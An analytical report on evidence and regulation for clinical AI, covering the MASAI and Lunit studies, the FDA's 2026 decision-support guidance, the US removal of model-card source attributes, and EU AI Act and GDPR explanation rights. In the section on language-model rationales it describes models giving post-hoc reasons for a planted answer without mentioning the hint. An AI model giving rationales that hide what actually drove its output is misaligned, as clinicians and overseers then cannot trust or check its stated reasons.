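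The doctors wanted much the same evidence for Lunit as for any other test. One asked "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity" and what standard the researchers had compared it with. The clinic had lowered the cut-off for an abnormal film from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormal films, and its figures for the new cut-off were a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. In the test sample, 91.3% of the films that Lunit classified as normal were normal.

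These figures are consistent only if about half of the test films were abnormal, so the 91.3% would not apply to a clinic with a different mix. In ten weeks of routine use, Lunit classified 69.8% of 587 films as abnormal. At the tested sensitivity and specificity, this would mean about 64% of the films were abnormal, which seems high for primary care. If only 20% were, Lunit should have flagged about 41%. Either the clinic's patients were unusually ill or the specificity was lower than in the test. The doctors' complaint that Lunit tended to "overcall certain things" fits a lower specificity, but the study did not measure accuracy in routine use.

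The doctors wanted more than performance figures. Lunit also displayed heat maps, which they found useful for locating one abnormality but confusing when the maps highlighted several areas. Some doctors missed being able to discuss the patient with a radiologist, or wanted a comparison with earlier films. One thought that being able to discuss the patient with the AI in this way might give him more confidence.

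The doctors accepted the threshold largely because a radiologist would check every film. One said that without that check, "100 percent of the responsibility" would fall on the family doctor, which she considered unfair. Their acceptance of Lunit is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a system like ChestLink.

### When a trial is enough

MASAI is strong evidence that hospitals can use a threshold without explaining individual scores. It tested a fixed version of the software in its intended setting and followed women long enough to count the cancers that screening missed. This is close to the evidence London asks for when he compares AI with drugs. If Sweden had required an explanation for every score, radiologists would have kept reading nearly twice as many scans and might have found fewer cancers.

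Few products have evidence of this quality. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 AI devices that the US regulator had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Even MASAI involved one centre, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Lång and colleagues are keeping the trial's mammograms to test updated software. This should show whether a new version scores the scans differently, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

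A trial is also of little help to a woman whose cancer appears a year after a clear result. The programme can tell her that only one radiologist read her scan because it scored 6 and the rule requires a second reader only for a 10. This accurately describes how the programme handled her case, but it does not explain why a scan with cancer in it scored 6.

Double reading might not have given the woman a better explanation, since two radiologists can also miss a cancer and be unable to say why. In either case, experts can re-examine the old scan. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The woman could learn from such a review whether a second reader might have seen her cancer, which would matter if she wanted to complain or sue. But an engineer would have to test the software itself to find out why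 it gave her a low score.

### Confident errors

Deferral protects patients only when the score indicates a problem. If the software gives a cancer a very low risk score, the second reader never sees the case, and a stricter cut-off catches it only by also sending that reader many more scans from healthy patients. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, the same version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the rest.

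Such errors are harder to discover when nobody reads the released cases. In MASAI, a radiologist could still notice a tumour on a scan that scored 2. With autonomous reporting, a missed tumour is found only if the patient returns or someone checks the film for another reason. If a new X-ray machine causes the software to classify abnormal films as normal, a log like MedLog might show that the software is releasing more films than before, but not which ones it misclassified.

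A hospital can find out by having radiologists read a random sample of released films. In the worked example, 0.8% of the released films were abnormal at the first hospital and 2.2% at the second. A sample of 100 would contain about one abnormal film at the first and two at the second, too few to tell the rates apart. A sample of 1,000 would contain about eight and 22, which is a clear difference. But the first hospital released only 2,420 films, so with a sample of 1,000, radiologists would read about 41% of the films that the threshold had spared them.

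## US rules on letting clinicians review the basis of a recommendation

US law is more lenient with software whose advice a clinician can check before acting than with software that acts alone, such as a program that clears X-rays without a clinician's review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works before they sell it.

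*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's guidance on which software qualifies. The agency issued it on 6 January to replace the 2022 version and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and a maker can meet the legal test in other ways.

### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

Software has to meet all four of the statutory criteria that FDA (2026) lists. In plainer words, its maker must intend it to:

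1. work without acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

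The first criterion rules out most of the systems in the studies of explanations and thresholds, because they read X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin. It also rules out software that analyses a "pattern", meaning repeated measurements of a signal, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A single blood glucose result is medical information, not a pattern. The FDA counts software as a device if, for example, it uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is getting worse. BEACON, the system in Bern that recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes, would almost certainly be a device if a company sold it in the US.

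The fourth criterion therefore matters mainly for software that works from the written record and individual test results, such as guideline tools, risk calculators and language models that read notes.

The third criterion allows software to advise clinicians but not direct them, so it may offer a list of possible treatments, even a ranked one, but not a specific diagnosis or treatment order. The FDA applied this strictly in its 2022 guidance. Software failed the criterion if it gave a risk score for a particular disease, which counted as a specific output, or a single recommendation. McCarty (2026) writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the 2022 version "set a dismal record for pushback".

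The 2026 version is more permissive, and Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists its treatment of single recommendations among the main changes. The FDA still says that a specific output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. This policy, called enforcement discretion, differs from an exemption because Congress has not changed the law and the FDA could reverse the policy.

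The FDA's examples include two risk scores, although the phrase "only one option" fits a choice of antibiotic better than it fits a percentage. One score predicts future cardiovascular events, and the other estimates the chance of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

### What the clinician should receive

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker supply four kinds of information:

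| Information | What it includes | Same for every patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose, the professionals who should use the software and the patients it is for | Yes |
| Inputs | Which data the software needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they must be | Yes |
| Development and validation | A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies | Yes |
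| Patient-specific information | Relevant facts about this patient, and what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values | No |

The first three don't depend on the patient, so a maker could print them in a leaflet. A doctor can use them to judge whether her patient resembles the people in the validation studies, but not to find out what determined that patient's result.

The last row is more useful at the bedside. In the invented intensive-care case, a note that the last two lactate samples had produced no result would have pointed the doctor to the clotted samples. She could have checked this without knowing how the model worked.

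The FDA goes further in places, saying that a clinician will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. One of its examples of acceptable software suggests treatments for kidney failure in this way and also reports any expected data missing from the record.

Another example comes closest to requiring an explanation. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, states its intended use clearly and does not intend it for urgent decisions. The FDA still considers it a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not reveal the key variables that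 influenced the recommendations. The FDA weighs these reasons together, so it is unclear whether the software would fail the test if only the key variables were missing.

If a maker lists the key variables, the guidance includes no test of whether the software relied on them. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, which can show that clinicians understand the list but not that the list is accurate.

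Complex software can meet the criterion. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a maker might describe, and it asks for the same background information however complex or proprietary the software is. A black box could therefore qualify if its maker described its development and validation well and gave clinicians enough information about each patient.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

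Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion no matter how well its maker documents it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also considers how much the software automates the decision.

The FDA's reasoning rests on automation bias, which it says can lead to two kinds of error. A clinician can follow incorrect advice, as the doctor in the invented case would have done if she had treated the woman for shock. A clinician can also fail to act because nothing prompted her, as might happen in Bern if a patient deteriorated while an old blood test kept the score low. The FDA thinks the bias increases when action is urgent, because the clinician cannot weigh other information properly.

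Some software calculates a cardiovascular risk score from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software when it predicts future cardiovascular events, unless the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

| Criterion | Future events | Next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met |
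| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Advice, not a specific output | Enforcement discretion covers the single result | Enforcement discretion is unavailable if another criterion fails |
| 4. Clinician can review the basis | Met if the maker supplies the information | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Result | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Device under FDA oversight |

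The FDA does not say which criterion the 24-hour version fails, but it is probably the fourth, because only the time frame has changed. A doctor who sees an 18% risk over ten years at a routine appointment can repeat the blood pressure measurement, look up how the score performed in similar patients and discuss treatment next month. If the software gives an 18% risk for the next 24 hours, she has to decide now whether to send the patient to hospital. The FDA would regulate only the 24-hour version, even though both could use equally simple formulas and come with equally faithful explanations.

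The boundary for time-critical decisions is unclear between 24 hours and the 90 days of the lung transplant example. Software that uses daily readings to predict when a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital counts as time-critical, although the FDA does not say how far ahead the software predicts. National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings. It also notes that the 6 January text still treated urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion in at least one place. The 29 January reissue deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier update, but several examples still cite urgency under "Criterion 3 or 4".

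Urgency is a sensible reason for closer regulation, but having more time does not prevent automation bias. Biased predictions misled the clinicians in the Michigan trial even though the clinicians were answering an online survey, not treating an emergency. The fourth criterion also depends on what the maker intends the software to do, and does not require evidence that clinicians review the basis of a recommendation in practice or catch errors when they do.

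Software that still counts as a device generally needs FDA clearance or approval before sale, unless its type is exempt or the agency has chosen not to enforce the rules. The FDA's review of evidence about the product partly makes up for the clinician's inability to check each recommendation, but how much depends on the quality of that evidence. Lunde found that very few FDA-cleared AI devices are linked to registered prospective trials.

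### Whether a language model's rationale would qualify

The guidance does not mention language models, but a maker could argue that a written rationale is what the fourth criterion requires. Suppose a model reads the notes of a man with kidney failure and suggests three treatments. For each one, it cites a guideline passage and the test results that make him eligible. On the screen, this could look much like the FDA's example of acceptable software.

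The two systems reach their recommendations differently. The software in the FDA's example applies the guideline, so the match between patient and guideline both supports the recommendation and shows where it came from. A language model might instead have followed a suggestion in an old referral letter and then found a guideline passage to support it. Models in the hint experiments similarly gave reasons for a planted answer, often without mentioning the hint.

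Whether a rationale is enough therefore depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical evidence for the recommendation, the doctor can check the passage and the test results, and an unfaithful rationale could still meet the requirement. If it means whatever led the software to its output, she cannot review it by reading the rationale, and the maker would need to test whether the stated reasons affected the output. The kidney example fits either meaning, but the mammogram example supports the second, because the FDA objected that clinicians could not see which variables had influenced the recommendations.

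The first meaning is easier to apply, and it fits the law's aim of having clinicians rely on their own judgement. But it depends on doctors' checks, which often failed in the CORA study when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer.

A general-purpose assistant that answers any medical question has no defined patient population, so its maker would struggle to show that the validation studies covered the patient being treated. The FDA also says it will regulate software that bases a specific diagnosis on information that cannot be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. A model that searches named guidelines would meet this condition more easily than one that answers from its training alone. Software that advises patients or their carers is outside the exemption, because the third criterion covers only advice to professionals.

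A rationale alone is therefore a weak case for exemption. A maker would have a stronger case if it limited the model to a specific, non-urgent use, validated the version on sale, showed the sources and flagged missing data. To satisfy the stricter meaning of "basis", it would also have to test whether the rationales accurately reflect how the model reached its recommendations.

### The 31 source attributes

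The FDA's recommendations on the fourth criterion matter only to makers who want to avoid device regulation. A separate federal rule, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has required developers to describe predictive tools in health-record software whether or not those tools are devices. ONC's certification programme for such software is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to National Law Review.

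From 2012, the certification programme required decision-support software to display a source or citation (ASTP/ONC, 2025). That works for an alert based on a published guideline, but a model fitted to patient records may have no publication to cite. A rule called HTI-1 therefore replaced the requirement in January 2025. Certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, must now give users access to 31 facts about that tool, called source attributes. Users must be able to read these in plain language, either on the screen or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

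Many people call the result a model card or a nutrition label. It overlaps with what the FDA recommends:

| Information | FDA's fourth criterion | Source attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Training data, validation and performance | Yes | Yes |
| Who developed and paid for the tool | No | Yes |
| Plans for maintenance and monitoring | No | Yes |
| How the logic applied to this patient | Yes, as a helpful addition | No |
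| Data missing for this patient | Yes | No |

Source attributes describe a tool but do not explain its outputs. In the invented intensive-care example, the hospital could have learned from them which patients the model was trained on, but not why it gave this woman a high risk. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, and to keep doing so after the hospital had installed them.

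### The decision to remove them

In December 2025, the government proposed a rule, HTI-5, to cut the cost of certification. The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), would delete 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements.

The final rule, which the office released on 26 October 2026, is much less sweeping. It deletes 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39 unchanged, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But it still removes the source attributes and the risk management requirement. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office, gives 28 December 2026 as the date most of the rule takes effect. The source attributes are therefore still required in early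 December, but only for a few more weeks.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the change, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, at the proposal stage, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

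The first reason is strong if model cards are meant to help at the bedside. But most clinicians in the electrocardiogram interviews wanted a guarantee of accuracy, and that has to come from someone who has checked the model. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters said the real readers are the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software. Such a team could compare the developer's performance figures with those from its own log, and a drop might reveal a problem like the one with evening appointments in New York. How often doctors open the card is a poor measure of its value to these teams.

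The cost argument is hard to assess. Pennic reports that ONC estimates the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year, but source attributes account for only part of this because the total includes savings from all the other criteria the rule deletes or revises.

ASTP/ONC also did not expect the proposed changes to alter how developers' products work, partly because developers had shown for years, in some cases more than a decade, that their software could perform the certified functions. This reasoning is plausible for long-established features that hospitals want, but weaker for source attributes, which had been required for less than a year when the proposal appeared. Developers also have less reason to keep publishing a tool's known weaknesses than to keep a feature that helps them sell it. The short period also weakens the claim about clinical usefulness, which there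 had been little time to demonstrate.

The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described the requirements as narrow, but among the few federal transparency protections for healthcare AI. The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade body, was more positive about HTI-5 as a whole and welcomed several of the changes, but its statement did not mention source attributes.

Nonalgorithmic uses a Medicare pilot called WISeR to show why it matters who pays for a tool. In WISeR, AI helps decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment, and the companies that supply the AI are paid partly from the savings on denied requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%.

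The AI may not have been wrong about those requests, because a system can be designed to approve clear cases and pass the rest to a person. WISeR also handles coverage decisions outside hospitals' record software, so the source attributes would probably not have applied to it. The figures are better evidence for keeping records of what reviewers change. They became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

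After 28 December, a company could build the cardiovascular risk score into a hospital's record software without FDA review and without source attributes. Nonalgorithmic argues that for many such tools, the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal minimum left. This somewhat overstates the gap. The score avoids FDA oversight only if clinicians can review its basis, so the company has a reason to publish much of the information that source attributes would contain. But no agency checks that information before the tool goes on sale, and the company can leave out the tool's funding source and monitoring plan.

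Hospitals may also find it harder to follow the nondiscrimination rule itself. The source attributes showed whether a tool used particular demographic data, which is one of the first things hospitals need to know when looking for bias. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the company chooses to disclose.

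## European rules that require logs but limit the right to an explanation

The European Union has no equivalent to the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its advice. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers ("providers") of "high-risk" systems to build software that can keep logs, and requires hospitals ("deployers") to store those logs and assign trained people to oversee the system. The Act also includes a right to an explanation, but it does not cover most patients whose care involves AI.

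### Two routes to high-risk status

Most clinical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device. Annex I of the Act lists the EU's product safety laws, including those on medical devices and laboratory tests. Software is high-risk under Annex I if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing as saying that this covers roughly Class IIa devices and above, and most laboratory tests. ChestLink, the autonomous X-ray reader, is Class IIb. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI devices to be high-risk, with exceptions such as some Class I devices that makers certify themselves.

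The other route is Annex III, which lists uses of AI rather than products. Only a few relate to healthcare, including deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, pricing health insurance, classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. The Copenhagen model that analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest would probably be covered.

### Logs, instructions and human oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the maker monitor the product after sale, and helping the hospital monitor it in use.

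The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. The Act has no such list for clinical systems, so a log that recorded far less than MedLog's nine fields could arguably comply, even if it did not show whether a doctor had seen the output.

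*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) disagrees and argues that a log of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles or to oversight that nobody exercises. This is a broad reading of a short provision, and a regulator might not accept it. But it makes practical sense, given how much the clinicians' annotations added in the Vietnamese tetanus pilot.

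Makers and hospitals must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). That minimum is short for medicine. In the MASAI trial, some cancers missed by screening were found up to two years later. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months might be unable to show which version of the software had scored the scan, or what score it gave. The hospital could hardly call six months appropriate for breast screening, but the Act leaves it to choose a better period. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the European Commission's online text of the provision, also makes the duty subject to other laws, particularly on data protection, which generally discourage keeping personal data longer than necessary.

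Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required data. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". Most of this information is the same for every patient, like the source attributes that the US is about to drop. A maker that provides explanations does not have to pass any specific test of whether they are faithful.

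Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The hospital has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

These conditions are sensible, but meeting them does not guarantee better decisions. In the trial with planted errors, bad AI advice misled physicians even though they had training and were free to ignore it. A hospital could comply with Article 14 without ever finding out whether its overseers catch mistakes.

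### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision about them relies on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, though they do not have to prove the harm first. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.

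Suppose an AI classifier finds nothing abnormal in a man's chest X-ray, his doctor sends him home, and a year later he learns that he has lung cancer. The classifier is high-risk because it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. Once the rules apply to it, the maker will have to provide logging and the hospital will have to keep the logs. But reading X-rays is not listed in Annex III, so the man has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The hospital's duty to tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them is also limited to Annex III, so he may never learn that the log exists.

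In a hypothetical case, a woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. Triage software puts her in the third of five priority groups, a nurse confirms this, and she has a heart attack while waiting. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists emergency triage. If the software is not a medical device, the hospital has to tell her that it used AI, and she can ask for an explanation.

However, software that uses a patient's symptoms to judge how urgently she needs treatment may well be a medical device. In draft guidelines from May 2026, quoted by Eglovitch, the Commission confirmed that triage systems can be devices. Those that meet the conditions for the device route "will be classified as high-risk pursuant to that provision and Annex I".

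The passage leaves unclear whether the woman keeps her right. A hospital could argue that the system is now high-risk through Annex I, so Article 86 no longer covers it. She could reply that Article 86 requires only that the system be listed in Annex III, and emergency triage is still listed there. Her reading seems slightly better. A July 2026 amendment to the Act expressly requires makers of systems that fall under both annexes to follow the approval procedure for devices, but it does not remove those systems from Annex III or mention patients' rights.

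| | X-ray classifier | Triage software that is not a device | Triage software that is a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to high-risk status | Annex I | Annex III | Annex I, according to the draft guidelines |
| Logs required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital must tell the patient it used AI | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | No | Yes | Unclear |

The distinction is hard to justify from the patient's point of view. Both patients came to harm after a hospital relied on software, and the man's cancer may be as serious as the woman's heart attack. The law treats the X-ray classifier mainly as a product that someone has to make safe, and triage as a decision about access to a service. The woman's claim resembles that of a person refused a loan, who needs reasons to contest the refusal. But if the man wants to complain or sue, he also needs to know what happened.

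Even where Article 86 applies, it may not give the woman an explanation of the software's output. She can ask about the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The hospital might reply that the software suggested the third group, and that the nurse agreed because the woman's pulse and blood pressure were normal. That would explain the nurse's decision, but not why the software gave so little weight to chest pain. A court might require more, particularly if the nurse had simply accepted the suggestion. The hospital would then depend on whatever the maker had told it about the software.

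Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, writes that Article 86 contains the only right the Act gives to affected people. The man can still complain to the authority that supervises AI products if he thinks someone has broken the Act, because Article 85 lets anyone do so. The authority might then examine the log, but it would not have to explain his case to him.

### The new timetable

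*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to start. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of a contact point for their supervisors.

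| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The parts of the Act that had not yet started, and that lawmakers did not postpone, begin to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide which duties it will limit for AI in regulated products |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, a year later than planned |
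| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The Act's duties on logs, instructions and oversight have all been postponed, but Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation, is in a later chapter that kept its original date. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, so the right has formally existed for four months.

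In practice, a patient would struggle to use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. The right applies to high-risk systems, but Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. One reading is that Annex III already identifies the systems well enough for Article 86 to apply. The other is that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet, so nobody has to provide an explanation under Article 86.

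The Act's treatment of older systems favours the second reading. Under Article 111, the Act generally applies to a high-risk system on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every triage system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so a hospital could argue that Article 86 does not yet cover any of them. The amending regulation does not resolve the question.

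The exception for older systems could also outlast the delay, because it depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the maker of an exempt model can keep selling it without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company could launch an X-ray classifier in July 2028 and sell it unchanged in 2032 without meeting the Act's logging requirements. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes this as a structural gap in the law.

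The need to avoid making hospitals replace working equipment overnight does not justify exempting new sales for years. The exemption also gives makers a reason to put off major improvements, since a significant redesign would make the full rules apply to the product. The exemption may matter less for products that makers redesign often. Products intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and these could include software for public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

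### Whether device law should take over

The manufacturers' trade groups MedTech Europe and BVMed campaigned for device law alone to cover medical AI. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* sets out the argument that complying with two laws makes regulation more complex and delays products that could help patients. The European Parliament supported exempting products covered by any of the listed product laws, including medical devices, from the Act's main duties, but the final compromise exempted only machinery.

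The concession for medical devices is more limited. The Commission can reduce particular duties on makers where device law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It can reduce the duties on logs, instructions and oversight in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19, among others, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26 or the right to an explanation in Article 86.

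A proposal from December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would go much further and treat devices as the amendment treats machinery. Almost none of the Act would apply to them directly, and the Commission would write requirements for AI into device law. The Parliament and the national governments were still considering it in mid-2026. Taylor Wessing expects the proposal to be the main forum for settling how the Act and device law fit together.

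Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and health policy, opposed the Parliament's version of this change in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It argued that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the safeguards that give the label meaning. It also warned of delays and legal uncertainty while hospitals were already using the technology.

Industry's argument is strongest on paperwork, because device makers already manage risks, run quality systems and prepare technical files for a notified body, and duplicating this work would do little for patients. But the Act already lets them combine these tasks with their work under device law. Health Action International somewhat overstates the loss, since a notified body would still assess devices and the Commission would be expected to carry over much of the Act. But the organisation is right that patients would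 not know how much protection they had kept until the new requirements came out.

The hospital's duties are the most likely to disappear. The amendment lists the parts of the Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The list includes the requirements on logging, transparency and oversight, and the manufacturer's duty to keep logs, but not Article 26, which requires the user to keep logs and appoint competent overseers. If lawmakers copied this model for devices, a manufacturer would still have to build a log into its X-ray classifier, but the AI Act would no longer require the hospital to keep it. The woman in the triage example could also lose her claim to an explanation if the software was a device, because Article 86 is not among the few provisions that would still apply.

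### The data-protection route

The man with the missed cancer might do better under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles him to a copy of the personal data the hospital holds about him, which should generally include his X-ray and the software's result if the hospital has kept them. The right covers personal data wherever it is stored, so a European hospital could not avoid it by keeping the log outside the official health record, as MedLog's designers suggest for US hospitals. A copy would show him what happened but not why the software classified his X-ray as normal.

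To learn that, he would need another part of Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in case C-203/22 in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

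The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, so that she could understand which of her data the agency had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also could not refuse outright by claiming a trade secret. It would have to show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh her rights against the agency's.

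This comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything in the AI Act. In the invented intensive-care case, a suitable answer would be that without the two repeat lactate orders, the estimated risk would have been 0.35 and no alert would have gone out. The model's own rationale would fail the court's test because it omits what determined the result. An audit log or a confidence score would also fail.

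Such an answer can still mislead by being selective. If several changes would each have prevented the alert, the hospital could report the one that sounded most medical and leave out the repeat orders. That should not satisfy the ruling, which requires an account of how the system used the data, but the patient could not easily discover the omission.

The rule's larger limitation is that it clearly covers only decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the intensive-care case, a doctor examined the patient and overrode the alert, so the decision was hers. Most systems in clinical studies also advise a person who then decides. Few patients can therefore invoke the ruling's demanding standard for explanations.

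A decision can fall under the rule even when a person is involved. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, C-634/21, the court held in 2023 that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. European data-protection authorities also advise that the person's involvement must be meaningful, which requires that the person have the authority and competence to change the result. If nurses accept nearly every category that triage software suggests, a patient could argue that the software made the decision.

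The same argument might apply to an X-ray that ChestLink reports as normal without a radiologist reading it. A family doctor may still see the report, but she would rely on it heavily. The man with the missed cancer could have a better claim to an explanation than a patient whose X-ray a radiologist had read with the help of AI. But the SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts, and a court might not extend it to a doctor who also examines the patient and takes a history.

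A hospital's log would be useful evidence in such a dispute. If nurses had changed only three of 5,000 triage categories assigned by the software, their review would look like a formality, though the software might have been right nearly every time. A patient's right to her own data would not give her access to these figures, because they come from other patients' records. She would need a court or a regulator to obtain them.

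The GDPR may change too. The Commission proposed amending it in the same package as the AI Act changes, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation.

### Britain's plans

Britain is outside the EU and is considering its own framework. A national commission advising on it published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices in Britain. The recommendations have three themes: proportionate regulation throughout a product's life, responsibility and safe management across the health system, and trust, transparency and predictability. Regulating a product throughout its life means continuing to check it after it goes on sale, which fits the evidence that models can do worse in new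 places or on new data.

The commission's chairs write that any technology needs evidence of its benefits, safety and wider consequences. People told the commission that they wanted accountability to remain clear, and patients, carers and the public consistently stressed human oversight. But under the GDPR, a decision usually falls outside the rules on explanation if a clinician meaningfully oversees it. Patients who want both oversight and an explanation would need a right to explanation that still applies when a clinician makes the final decision.
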